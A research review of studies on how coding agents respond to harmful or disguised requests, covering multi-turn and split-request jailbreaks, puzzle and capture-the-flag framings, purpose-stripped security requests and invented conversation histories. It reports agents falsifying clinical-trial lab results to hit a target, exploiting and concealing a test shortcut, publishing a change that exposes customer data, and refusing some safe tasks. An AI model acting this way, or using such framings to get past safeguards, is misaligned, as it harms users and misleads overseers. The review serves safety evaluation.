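Kumar and Maple consider CodeJailbreaker the closest earlier attack to their own, but note that it puts the whole attack in one prompt. A filter that checks individual messages for a disguised purpose might catch CodeJailbreaker but miss a session that builds up context over several exchanges.

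### From an empty folder to a whole project

*Breaking the Code* (Saha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines the same question for agents with files and tools. Its benchmark, JAWS-Bench, first appeared in October 2025 and varies how much code the agent starts with. In an empty workspace, the agent has to write a malicious program from a description. In the other two settings, it has to complete a missing part of a single malicious file or of a malicious project with several files. The main tests used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent.

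Saha and colleagues report average compliance of 61% in the empty workspace, 78% with a single file and 84% with a whole project. The 61% does not match the average for the six models listed in their results table. It appears to include a seventh, Llama 3 8B, for which the table gives no results in the other two settings. The percentages below are averages for only the six models with results in all three settings.

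| Workspace | Agent complied | Agent wrote harmful code | Harmful code also ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 56.2 | 54.3 | 28.1 |
| One incomplete file | 77.7 | 71.2 | 4.3 |
| Project with several files | 84.0 | 74.1 | 31.3 |

The rise in compliance is therefore slightly larger than the published averages suggest. Some of the models that were most cautious at the start had the largest increases. GPT-4.1 complied with 33% of requests in the empty workspace and 98% with a single file. Mistral Large's compliance fell from 77% to 57%, which Saha and colleagues attribute to trouble following the editing instructions rather than greater caution.

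Harmful text is an imperfect measure of harm because the code often fails to run, as the last column shows. Fewer than half of the harmful results ran without errors even when the agent had a whole project to build on. With a single file, almost none did, often because the agent could not insert its code in the right place. Kumar and Maple give no comparable figure, so we don't know what share of their programming answers would have worked.

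The tasks in the three settings also differ in how much the agent contributes. In the empty workspace it writes the whole program, while in the full project nearly all the code already exists and the agent adds one function. These two settings give the fairest comparison, because Saha and colleagues generated the projects from the same malicious requests. Compliance was about 28 percentage points higher in the full project. The user made only one request in each case, so the increase did not require a long conversation.

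Saha and colleagues also tested the same models with and without an agent, using openly malicious requests and an empty workspace. The average share of harmful results rose from 31% without the agent to 45% with it. The paper reports a 1.6-fold increase because it averages the seven models' separate ratios. Judging from the logs, one likely reason for the rise is that the harness sent its standard message to continue after a model refused. The model then planned again, reinterpreted the request as an educational example and wrote the code. GPT-4.1 was the exception, and its share fell from 34% to 15%. It often asked the user for clarification, but the test was automated and nobody was there to reply.

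In another test on the malicious projects, Saha and colleagues added an instruction to assess the request and the workspace for potential harm before starting work. Compliance fell by roughly 19 to 43 percentage points for four of the five models and hardly changed for the fifth, Qwen3. This suggests that some agents can recognise a malicious project but don't look for one unless told to. Because the test included only malicious projects, it does not show how often the instruction would make an agent refuse legitimate work.

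### Whether a longer history weakens refusals

One explanation for the Copilot result is that agents become less likely to refuse as a session gets longer. Other studies offer little evidence that this happens in general. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) split the task of introducing a security flaw into three requests that looked like ordinary work. Nine coding agents produced code with a working flaw in 53% to 86% of cases. When the researchers asked four of the agents for the flaw directly, the rate was between 0% and 20%.

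The agents normally began each of the three requests in a new session, with no memory of the earlier ones. Steinberg and Gal then repeated the test with the whole conversation kept in memory. The agents produced fewer flaws or about the same number, whereas they should have produced more if a longer history weakened refusals. The rate of flaws fell by 22.6 percentage points for GPT-5.3, 15.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 10.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 for GPT-5.4, and barely changed for the Gemini models. Steinberg and Gal write that memory closes about half of the gap between split and direct requests, but by these figures it closes at most about a third for any of the four GPT and Claude models.

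The two experiments are not equivalent, because none of the split requests in MOSAIC-Bench looked harmful on its own, while in the Copilot sessions the model could read the harmful requests directly. Memory could therefore help an agent in MOSAIC-Bench notice what the requests added up to, and this benefit may have hidden any loss of caution that memory also caused.

Other comparisons of short and long exchanges have found mixed results. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports refusal rates for eight models on harmful tasks that involve tools. The rates in single exchanges and longer runs differed by 6.3 percentage points on average, with four models refusing more in the longer runs and four refusing less. The researchers caution that the prompts and tools also differed between the two settings. In ordinary programming work, longer exchanges can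 make models too cautious. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) found no refusals when models wrote code in one step, but some when they edited or extended it over several turns.

There is also evidence that a long session isn't necessary. In *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that models wrote content they would otherwise refuse when a coding task required it, even if the whole task arrived in a single prompt. By contrast, the one-step code fix in the Copilot study had no effect. The two studies used different models and tasks, and how naturally the harmful content fits the work may also matter.

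### Pressure to improve a score

Kumar and Maple suggest that when harmful text is just another input to a task, declining to supply it looks like failing to finish the work, and a score makes that failure visible. In their sessions, the user's comments about the score followed a fixed script regardless of any real result, so the pressure came entirely from what the user said. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) similarly proposes that agents under pressure treat refusal as a failure even when a task has no safe solution.

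The largest relevant test is *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, by Li, Fung and colleagues (2025). It contains 40 scenarios in which a performance target conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety rule. In one, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. Although nobody had asked it to falsify anything, one model changed the laboratory results of the other 25 so that they would qualify.

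Violation rates for the twelve models ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Kumar and Maple also tested, broke the rules in 43.8% of runs. The researchers later asked the eleven models that had committed violations to judge their own, and seven called at least 82% of them unethical. Similarly, models in the Copilot study wrote content in a session that they had refused to write in the chat.

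Li and colleagues wrote each scenario in two versions. One ordered the agent to reach the target, and the other only made clear that the target was important. Among the pairs in which both versions ran to completion, agents broke the rules in 34% of the runs with an order and 29% of those without, so the firmer wording added little. Every version included a target, so the benchmark can't show how many of the violations the target caused.

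*EAIR* (2026) compares two levels of pressure on agents that pay compensation to customers under a spending cap. Violations occurred in 21 of 30 runs under mild pressure and 26 of 30 under strong pressure. The difference of five runs could easily be due to chance. The stronger condition also changed the wording of the instructions, the stated consequences and the warnings from a manager together.

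Pressure to improve a score is thus a plausible cause of the Copilot result, but these experiments don't establish it, and the Claude results give reason to doubt it was the only cause. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 never broke a rule to reach a target, and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, did so in only 1.3% of runs. Yet both Claude models in the Copilot study, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, wrote every harmful answer, as did the Gemini models. Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 may be more susceptible to targets than the Opus models. Running the Copilot session without the score could help to settle this.

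## Which wording changes an agent's conduct, and why

A task frame usually changes several things at once, such as the purpose of the work, its setting and what is at stake. *Mapping the Exploitation Surface* (Mouzouni, 2026) varied these one sentence at a time in about 10,000 trials with seven models. Sentences that turned the work into a search for hidden things had a large effect on some models, while assurances that nothing could go wrong had no detectable effect.

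### One sentence at a time

In each trial, the agent had to write a small function (such as one that sorts a list), run a set of tests and submit the resulting score. Mouzouni had planted a shortcut in the program that ran the tests. If a certain hidden file existed, the program reported a perfect score without checking the function. An agent could discover the shortcut by reading the program. The function and the hidden file's name and location varied between trials.

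All 37 versions of the agent's standing instructions told it to respect all rules and access policies, and they differed by only one sentence. Five models received every version, usually 50 times each, and two newer models received eight of them. The table gives the percentage of trials that Mouzouni counted as exploitation, with a range where there were repeat runs.

| What the sentence did | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 |
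|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0–2 | 0–2 | 0–4 | 0 | 0 |
| Called the work a puzzle | 38–40 | 20 | 8–10 | 0 | 0 |
| Called it a capture-the-flag contest | 32–34 | 8–10 | 10–14 | 14 | 0 |
| Mentioned possible easter eggs | 22 | 10–12 | 4–6 | 4 | 0 |
| Asked for a check of hidden files | 18 | 13 | 6–12 | 4–10 | 0 |
| Put the agent on a red team | 10 | 2 | 0 | 18 | 0 |

In a capture-the-flag contest, players search a computer system for a planted piece of text. Easter eggs are surprises that programmers hide in software. A red team attacks a system to test it.

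Other sentences made the work sound harmless or worthwhile. Mouzouni told Claude Sonnet 4 that the setting was a sandbox, that nothing would persist, or that finding weaknesses would improve security. Each of these statements produced one case in 50. Bonuses, threats of dismissal, a public leaderboard and deadlines produced no cases on this model, which is another reason to doubt that score pressure alone explains the Copilot result.

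The sandbox result is compatible with the ablation by Ge and colleagues, in which a test frame alone removed most of an agent's refusals. Their frame gave a reason for the risky operation itself, whereas a sentence about a sandbox gives an agent that is writing a sorting function no reason to open a hidden file.

### What 50 trials can exclude

The true rate can be above zero even when the count is 0 in 50. If the true rate were 7.1%, an experiment of this size would still produce no cases about 2.5% of the time, so 7.1% is the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. With a true rate of 3%, about 22% of such experiments would produce none. For the sandbox sentence, with one case in 50, the upper limit is about 11%.

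To show that a sentence differs from a baseline with no cases in 50, the significance test that Mouzouni used requires at least six cases in the group given that sentence. A sentence with a true rate of 5% would produce six or more only about 4% of the time, although Mouzouni puts the chance of detecting such an effect at about 30%. The experiment is good evidence against effects as large as that of the puzzle sentence, but it does not rule out effects of a few per cent, which would matter to a company whose agents carry out thousands of tasks.

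GPT-4.1 produced no cases in 1,850 trials, which puts the upper limit on its overall rate at 0.2%. That figure averages over 37 sentences, most of which had little effect on any model. The upper limit for the puzzle sentence alone is 7.1%. Mouzouni reports that GPT-4.1 never explored outside the project folder and suspects that its training taught it to stay within the task, but could not check this without access to the training.

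Some of the positive results are also weaker than they look. The capture-the-flag effect does not differ significantly from the baseline on DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5-mini, two of the four models on which Mouzouni describes it as replicated. In another experiment with the same kind of hidden file, GPT-5-mini produced no cases under either the puzzle or the capture-the-flag sentence.

### Opening the hidden file and cheating with it

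The study's measure of exploitation is its weakest part. A trial counted as exploitation if any of the agent's tool calls contained a word linked to the shortcut, such as "override" or "bypass". An agent that opened the hidden file and did nothing with it would count, because the file's name contained such a word. An agent that obeyed the instruction to check hidden files would also count.

Two published logs differ in whether the agent disclosed a shortcut. In a capture-the-flag trial, the agent read the hidden file, wrote a correct function anyway and reported the shortcut as its finding. In an easter-egg trial, the agent ran the tests, renamed the hidden file so that the shortcut stopped working, and then checked its function with its own tests. Its final report did not mention the shortcut. Mouzouni interprets the renaming as concealment. An honest engineer might also disable a shortcut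 before testing again, but would be expected to mention it.

In both logs the hidden file was already in place, so the test program would have reported a perfect score whatever the agent wrote, and the score can't distinguish honest work from cheating. The 38–40% for the puzzle sentence is best read as the share of trials in which the agent took an interest in the hidden file, and an unknown part of that share is misconduct. Mouzouni argues that the true rates are probably higher because the rule misses exploits that avoid the listed words, but the rule can also flag trials that contain no exploit.

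The study has other limits. Mouzouni worked alone, though the code and data are public. Most of the models date from 2025 or earlier. On the five most effective sentences, the two newest, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, averaged 0.8% and 0%, compared with 9.2% for o4-mini. The decline could be due to better safety training or to a lack of skill in such small models. Cheating on a programming test also damages nothing, so an agent might be more willing to do it than to delete someone's files.

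### Surface cues

Researchers have offered several explanations for why wording changes what an agent does, and more than one may be true. The simplest is that models respond more to superficial features of a text, such as its format or particular words, than to its meaning.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of Llama 3 8B with and without the few formatting markers that a chat program normally adds after the user's message. The model refused 96% of a set of harmful requests with the markers and 58.9% of the same requests without them.

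The format in which an agent learns about its tools can have a similar effect. A harness usually describes each tool in a schema, a rigid, machine-readable format. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B the same harmful requests with and without an agent's usual context, including these descriptions. Refusals fell from 58% without that context to 3% with it.

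To find the cause, they looked inside the model. Refusal in language models is associated with a *refusal direction*, the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and on harmless requests. The position of a new request along this direction gives it a score. Pan and colleagues measured how well the scores separated harmful from harmless requests, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

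| Input to Llama 3.1 8B | Separation |
|---|---|
| Chat, no tools | 0.927 |
| Agent, tools described in a schema | 0.740 |
| Agent, same descriptions in plain text | 0.885 |
| Agent, schema filled with made-up words | 0.776 |

Plain text restored most of the separation, while removing the meaning but keeping the schema restored little. Two other models showed the same pattern. Part of the drop comes from the measuring method, because the direction was derived from chats and then applied to agents. Deriving it from agent inputs instead gave a separation of 0.834 for Llama, which eliminated about half of the loss. But the format also affected behaviour. Having models assess each request with plain-text tool descriptions before acting raised the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6%, and an assessment that kept the schema worked less well.

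A single trigger word cannot explain Mouzouni's results. Three of the four most effective sentences for Claude Sonnet 4 contained the word "hidden", but the fourth, the capture-the-flag sentence, did not. An instruction to list every file produced no cases, and a sentence about a coding competition produced only 4%, even though both resemble sentences that worked. The model may still have reacted to a more complicated pattern of words. Testing this would require many paraphrases of each sentence, and Mouzouni used one.

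### Gaps in safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) argues instead that a model acquires its abilities from much more varied text than its safety training covers, so it may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form. The paper calls this mismatched generalisation. For coding agents, this would mean that the model has learned to decline harmful requests in conversation but has seen few of them as steps in software work.

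Comparisons between chats and tool use fit this explanation. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched versions of harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. Qwen3-14B, which had refused 75% of the requests in chat, had the highest rate. The researchers inspected the calls without executing them.

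Adding pressure to the wording had less effect than this switch to tools. The added pressure raised the rate from 52% to 66% for Qwen3-14B and from 29% to 35% for Mistral 7B, but did not raise it for the other three models. However, the versions with tools also named the tools in the request, so the wording changed along with the tools.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* tested agent wording and tool access separately in eight models. Telling the models to behave as agents without giving them tools changed refusal rates little. When tools were visible but the prompt asked for an answer in ordinary prose, refusals fell in all eight models. An explicit instruction to use a tool lowered refusal rates further. The total drop from chat to tool use ranged from 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points.

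Refusal also appears to come from the later stages of training, so the examples used there plausibly set its limits. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared OLMo-3 before and after those stages. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the similarity between the earlier and later versions was only 0.155 for the refusal direction, compared with 0.757 for the model's representation of moral content.

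None of this identifies a particular gap in training coverage. *Tool Mediation* states that its experiments cannot determine which stage of training caused the difference. Without knowing the training examples, a critic can attribute almost any failure to missing coverage. Missing coverage also doesn't predict which of Mouzouni's sentences would work, since puzzles and sandboxes are both ordinary topics in ordinary English.

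Some models seem to have learned caution that they do not apply unless reminded. When Gupta and colleagues added safety reminders to the standing instructions, the share of refused requests that led to unsafe calls fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. Saha and colleagues had similarly found that most of their agents complied with requests less often when told to check for harm.

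### A different idea of the task

Mouzouni proposes that an agent's conduct depends on whether it judges an action to be part of its task, rather than on whether the action breaks a rule. If the task is described as a puzzle with hidden clues, opening a hidden file is part of the work. Describing the setting as a sandbox lowers the stakes, but the task is still to write a function, and the hidden file is still irrelevant to it. The explanation also fits the experiment by Ge and colleagues, in which the wording made the risky operation a step in the work the user had requested.

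This explanation is the only one that accounts for both the sentences that worked and those that failed. However, Mouzouni developed it from these same results, and the counting method favours it. A sentence that suggests there are hidden things to find will lead an agent to look for them, and looking was enough to count. To show that the agent had stopped applying the rule, the study would need to record whether the agent used the shortcut to avoid the work.

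The puzzle and capture-the-flag sentences also replaced the usual description of the agent as a software engineer. The easter-egg sentence kept that description and still produced 22% on Claude Sonnet 4, so removing the description can't explain the whole effect, though it may explain why the puzzle sentence had a larger one.

An agent can exploit a shortcut even when the wording hasn't changed its idea of the task. In the further experiment, Mouzouni hid a secret key in the system's settings, where a single command would reveal it. Claude Sonnet 4 exploited this in 12 of 100 baseline trials, in which the instructions mentioned no puzzle or contest. The rate rose to 68% with the puzzle sentence and 80% with the capture-the-flag sentence. When the shortcut was in a configuration file that took more steps to find and understand, no sentence raised the rate above 4%. How easy a shortcut is to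 reach seems to matter at least as much as the wording.

Mouzouni presents the explanation as a description of the pattern, not a proven mechanism. The same results could arise if the puzzle sentence made the rule less prominent or made exploration more likely.

### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

An agent might also recognise that an operation is harmful and carry it out anyway. This is possible only if the model's assessment of harm is at least partly separate from its decision to refuse.

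Zhao and colleagues found evidence that three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters represent harmfulness separately from refusal. At the end of the user's message, the models' internal activity mainly reflected whether the request was harmful, but after the formatting markers that end the prompt, it mainly reflected whether the model would refuse.

They then intervened in this activity. After giving the model a harmless request, they asked it whether the request could cause harm. The correct answer was "no". Shifting the activity in the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "yes", but shifting it in the refusal direction generally did not. The first intervention therefore changed the model's judgement of the request, while the second mostly affected whether it produced words of refusal.

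The separation also appears when models have tools. In the *Tool Mediation* study, a harmfulness direction derived from chats distinguished harmful from harmless requests in tool use, with scores between 0.758 and 0.913. But at the same harmfulness reading, the models refused less often with tools than in chat. The gap was widest among the third of harmful requests with the lowest harmfulness readings, where refusal rates differed by 43 to 98 percentage points. Many risky operations in software work would probably have similarly low readings, since they look harmful only in some circumstances.

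Other measurements suggest a closer connection between the harmfulness and refusal directions. Gupta and colleagues found similarities between 0.69 and 0.86 in their five models, whereas Zhao and colleagues found only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Their methods explain at least part of the difference. Zhao and colleagues measured harmfulness at the end of the user's message, but Gupta and colleagues measured both directions just before the model's answer. By then the model is about to refuse most harmful requests, so comparing harmful with harmless requests partly measures refusal too. The similarity also varies by layer, and *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

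A weakened refusal signal only partly explains unsafe actions. Gupta and colleagues restored the signal during tool use to its level in chat. In four of the five models, this prevented only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls. In the fifth, Gemma 3 27B, it prevented 90%, but almost always because the model stopped calling any tool.

None of these teams used debugging or testing frames, so the effect of a false test on these signals is unknown. Zhao and colleagues examined several kinds of jailbreak. Strings of optimised characters and elaborate templates generally suppressed the refusal signal, though in some cases the harmfulness signal still indicated a harmful request. Persuasive wording sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal itself. An invented reason for an operation resembles persuasion more than a string of characters, so it may work by lowering the harmfulness signal. Measuring both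 signals for the same operation, requested directly and as a test, would show whether it does.

### Recognising a risk and acting anyway

Tests show a gap between the risks agents can recognise and how they act. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) reports near-perfect scores when agents answered questions about risks, but an average pass rate of 13.3% when they had to act safely in comparable situations. This doesn't prove that the agents knowingly did harm, because an agent that can identify a risk when asked may not consider it while working. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more direct contradiction, in which agents sometimes expressed refusal in words while making the prohibited tool call.

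*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on coding agents. It has 212 realistic software tasks, each with a risk of a specific harm, such as leaking a password or deleting protected data. In some tasks, the user requests the harmful action or presents it as necessary to the work. In others, the instruction or misleading information is in the material the agent reads. A program then checks the state of the machine and its records to see whether the harm occurred.

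The researchers paired each harmful task with a harmless one that requires similar skills, and ran each four times. They scored a task for safety only if the agent completed the harmless version all four times, so that an agent would not look safe because it lacked skill. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 met this condition on 92.0% of the tasks and caused verified harm on 20.9% of those.

A task counted as harmful if any of the four runs caused harm, so the rate for a single run lies between 5.2% and 20.9%. Feng and colleagues also turned off Claude Code's permission checks, so users who keep them on should see less harm.

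Skilled models still caused harm, and at different rates. In OpenAI's Codex, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol each completed 97.2% of the twins, but Qwen3.8-Max caused harm on 24.3% of the qualifying tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 63.6%.

In one published run, a user asked the model Kimi K3 for a change that would let anyone download a company's internal support files without logging in. Kimi K3 noted that this would expose customers' data and considered pausing. It then reasoned that its instructions in Codex were to work autonomously and never ask for approval, made the change and published it. In another run with the same instructions, it concluded that autonomy did not override its judgement about safety, and stopped. This resembles a kind of failure that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described, in which a model's safety training conflicts with its training to follow instructions.

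Feng and colleagues note that Codex's standing instructions tell the agent to continue until it has fully solved the problem, while Mini-SWE-agent's do not. GLM-5.3 caused harm on 28.4% of qualifying tasks in Mini-SWE-agent and 77.0% in Codex, though it succeeded equally often on the twins in both. But for the other eight models tested in both harnesses, the harm rates differed by at most 5.2 points, and three of those models had slightly lower rates in Codex. Instructions to persist therefore can't be a general explanation for the harm, and the two harnesses differ in other ways that could have affected GLM-5.3.

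The examples show that an agent can describe a danger and then cause it, but not how often this happens. The reasons an agent writes down may also differ from what determined its action.

Sometimes the agent recognises the danger but misjudges its own precautions. In another run, an agent suspected that a program supplied with the project was malicious, and tested it on copies of the files in a temporary folder that it called a sandbox. The folder did not restrict where the program could write, and during the test the program left ten junk files in the real project. The agent then rejected the program and finished the job safely by other means.

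## Cybersecurity requests whose purpose is hidden or claimed

Security work is the hardest setting in which to judge an operation by its purpose, because defenders and intruders use the same tools. A company's security team scans its own network for weak points and runs exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, to check whether a repair worked. An intruder can run the same scan and exploits against the same machines. Only the team is authorised, and the evidence for that is usually a contract or a job title that an agent can't inspect.

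Models respond to the purpose a request states. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes two requests to find files in cloud storage that probably contain passwords, download them and erase the recent access logs. Only the introductions differed, yet three leading models refused one request and complied with the other. This single example doesn't show how often an introduction decides the outcome.

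A user can also leave out the purpose. For example, a user might ask for a program that collects new files from a folder, compresses them and sends them to a remote server every night. Each step is routine, and the program could be backing up files or stealing them, depending on who owns the files and the server.

### Requests with the purpose removed

In *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such requests. They divided cybersecurity into fields and subfields and generated requests that left out the malicious purpose. Several language models then judged whether fulfilling each request would still provide a harmful capability. Xu and colleagues gave the resulting set of about 2,200 requests to nine agents in OpenHands, which Saha and colleagues also used.

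Safety varied widely between subfields, so a benchmark that covers only a few of them can give a misleading picture of an agent. The variation may come from how easily an agent can recognize a task's purpose from its steps, rather than from gaps in the agent's training. The purpose is clear when an attack technique has almost no everyday use, but much harder to recognize when the technique is also part of ordinary system administration.

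Xu and colleagues compared refusals based on the request alone with a guardrail that checked every step of the work. The guardrail detected significantly more of the harmful requests, though it still missed a non-trivial share. It probably did better partly because the work exposes facts that the request omits, such as where the files in the backup example would go, and partly because repeated checks give more chances to detect a problem.

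Repeated checks also create more chances for a false alarm. If a guardrail wrongly stopped 1% of harmless steps, and its errors were independent, it would interrupt about 18% of harmless 20-step tasks (1 − 0.99²⁰). Before adopting such a check, a company therefore needs to know its false alarm rate as well as how much it improves detection.

The same study also tested a less resource-intensive alternative, a dry run, in which the model that would do the work first reasons through the actions it would take and their plausible consequences, without executing anything. The dry run achieved a meaningful part of the guardrail's gain.

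A dry run gives the model no new facts, so the request alone was enough for it to catch any problem it finds during the dry run. At least some of the agents' original failures must therefore have come from not thinking ahead, rather than from a lack of evidence.

However, thinking ahead can't give the agent facts it doesn't have. In the earlier `run-output` example, an agent doing a dry run would predict that the files disappear, but not that a colleague needs them. Thinking ahead might also fail when a user gives a false purpose, because the model could include the lie in the consequences it imagines. Requests with no stated purpose don't test for this second failure.

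*LITMUS* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents in real operating systems, provides separate evidence that deliberating before acting helps. In its tests, the agent OpenClaw received a written instruction to consider a request's risk first and refuse if the request met either of two conditions. The attack success rate fell from 71.51% to 18.23% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 40.64% to 9.97% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Requests to execute code generally remained the hardest to stop, still succeeding 31.88% and 14.49% of the time with the two models, respectively. These rates cover only attacks, so they don't show how much legitimate work the instruction would block.

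### Concealed aims and longer tasks

In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured refusals of harmful and safe tasks. Their benchmark has 375 harmful tasks and 60 safe ones, which agents carry out with 53 simulated tools. The tasks cover fraud, harassment, invasion of privacy and computer intrusion. Ma and colleagues graded the harmful tasks by how well the request concealed its aim and how many tool calls the work required.

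Refusals fell as concealment increased, for nearly every model and task length. The concealment techniques varied, and included hiding the harm inside a plausible workflow and using jailbreak rhetoric. The result therefore supports the general claim that disguise reduces refusals, but doesn't isolate the effect of a false professional purpose.

Task length had no consistent effect on refusal rates. Some models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, had higher refusal rates on the longest tasks than on the shortest. Ma and colleagues attribute this to agents failing at the harder tasks and those failures being counted as refusals, which would make the agents look more cautious than they are.

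The researchers also ran every task both with the agent choosing its own tools and with the correct tool supplied for each step. The table gives refusal rates for five of the eight models.

| Model | Harmful, agent chose tools | Safe, agent chose tools | Harmful, tools supplied | Safe, tools supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.87 | 8.33 | 91.47 | 18.33 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 76.00 | 10.00 | 95.20 | 35.00 |
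| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.47 | 1.67 | 78.13 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 74.40 | 0.00 | 93.87 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 27.20 | 1.67 | 70.13 | 1.67 |

All eight models refused harmful tasks more often when the researchers supplied the tools. Ma and colleagues conclude that the effort of planning suppresses a model's caution. This is hard to reconcile with their explanation of the results on longer tasks, that planning failures often registered as refusals. If they did, removing the need to plan should have lowered the refusal rate.

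Alternatively, the supplied tools may have made the aim easier to see. A model given the correct sequence of operations does not have to work out what the request involves, and a dry run is meant to have the same effect. Showing the model the tools without requiring it to use them could help separate the two explanations.

Some models were also more cautious with safe tasks. GPT-5-Mini refused 6 of the 60 safe tasks when it chose its own tools and 21 when the researchers supplied them. Qwen3-235B-Instruct refused none in either case, although 0 in 60 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The safe tasks varied in length but not in concealment, so the results can't measure how often an agent would refuse an honest security engineer whose request resembles a disguised attack.

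Before each harmful task, Ma and colleagues also asked the models whether it could cause harm, and the models put the probability above 99%. Concealment evidently didn't prevent them from flagging possible harm when asked. Earlier studies similarly found that agents can describe risks that they then fail to act on. But the researchers report this check only for harmful tasks, so a model that answers "yes" to every such question would score just as well.

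### Stopping partway through

Most models in this experiment decided at the start whether to refuse. Only 2.9% of the refusals by Qwen3-235B-Instruct came after work had begun, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5. In one published run, an agent collected public background information about a company and a person and stored its notes. It then refused to create a false identity and send a deceptive email.

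Ma and colleagues measured harm as the share of a task's harmful steps that the agent completed. GPT-5 scored 0.137 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.789. They see this as evidence that monitoring during the work limits harm.

However, the score mostly follows the overall refusal rate. Qwen3-235B-Instruct almost never stopped partway, yet it had the third-lowest score, 0.242, because it refused about three quarters of the harmful tasks at the start. A late refusal is more useful when the early steps are harmless, as in the published run, than when the first step does damage.

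### The same question after different conversations

In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) kept the request fixed and changed the conversation before it. They took 150 real questions from Security StackExchange, a public question-and-answer site. Fifty were benign, fifty were high-risk, and fifty were ambiguous because the capability had both good and bad uses or the user's authorisation was unclear. Eight models answered in text, without tools, so the experiment measures the help they offered, not what an agent would execute.

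Yang and colleagues separated refusals from bounded assistance, in which the model gives useful advice but withholds the operational part. They also recorded provider blocks, in which the company's service returns no answer from the model. When asked directly, the models answered nearly all the benign questions in full. On high-risk questions, GPT-5.6 Luna often gave bounded assistance, Qwen3-Next usually complied, and the provider often blocked requests to GPT-5.6 Sol.

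In one test, the researchers inserted two invented earlier exchanges in which the assistant had either accepted or refused the same question. The rate of full compliance on the ambiguous questions was 75.3% with no history, 57.8% after the refusals and 81.0% after the acceptances.

Yang and colleagues conclude that a refusal in the history has a stronger effect than an acceptance, since compliance fell by 17.5 percentage points after refusals and rose by only 5.75 after acceptances. But the models already complied with most of these questions, so compliance had much more room to fall than to rise. Refusals reduced the number of full answers from 301 to 231, and acceptances reduced the number of other outcomes from 99 to 76. Both are falls of 23%, so the two histories had about the same effect relative to the room available.

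Counting only refusals would miss most of the change after the invented refusals. Refusals rose from 9 to 35, while bounded assistance rose from 76 to 128 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which departed from the general pattern, answered 47 of the 50 ambiguous questions in full when asked directly, 39 after the refusals and 35 after the acceptances, so even an apparent precedent for helping made it more cautious.

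The invented refusals hardly changed the responses to benign questions, and 397 out of 400 were still full answers. The researchers tested high-risk questions only with invented acceptances. In their worked example, MiniMax M2.5 refused a question when asked directly but complied after the invented acceptances.

The models complied more often after an acceptance than after refusals, even when the acceptance concerned an unrelated topic. In a smaller test on 20 ambiguous questions, they complied in 41.9% of cases after refusals, 67.5% after the assistant had apparently helped with an unrelated password reset, and 76.9% after it had apparently accepted the question itself. Yang and colleagues compare the unrelated acceptance with a refusal, not with a direct request, so much of the 25.6-point difference could come from the refusals lowering compliance.

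Refusals again lowered compliance when the researchers generated answers repeatedly for another set of 20 questions and five models. Compliance was 93.0% when the questions were asked directly, 74.3% after refusals and 90.0% after acceptances. Acceptances did not raise compliance this time, although the 93.0% starting rate left little room for an increase.

### Breaking a security task into parts

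Another test used a longer invented conversation about the task. In it, the assistant explained the topic, assessed whether the idea was feasible and gave a limited example. The user then asked for another version, saying either that someone had reviewed the example or that it did not work. The table gives the percentage of full answers for each class, based on 25 questions and eight models.

| Class of question | Asked directly | After the conversation, example reviewed | After the conversation, example did not work |
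|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 99.5 | 90.0 | 93.0 |
| Ambiguous | 72.0 | 49.5 | 53.0 |
| High-risk | 51.0 | 32.0 | 35.0 |

The conversation lowered compliance in every class, including the benign one. Reporting a failure turns the final request into a kind of debugging. Compared with saying that someone had reviewed the example, it raised compliance by 3.2 percentage points in the main test but lowered it by 9.7 points in repeated runs. The experiment therefore gives no consistent evidence that a broken example makes a model more likely to help.

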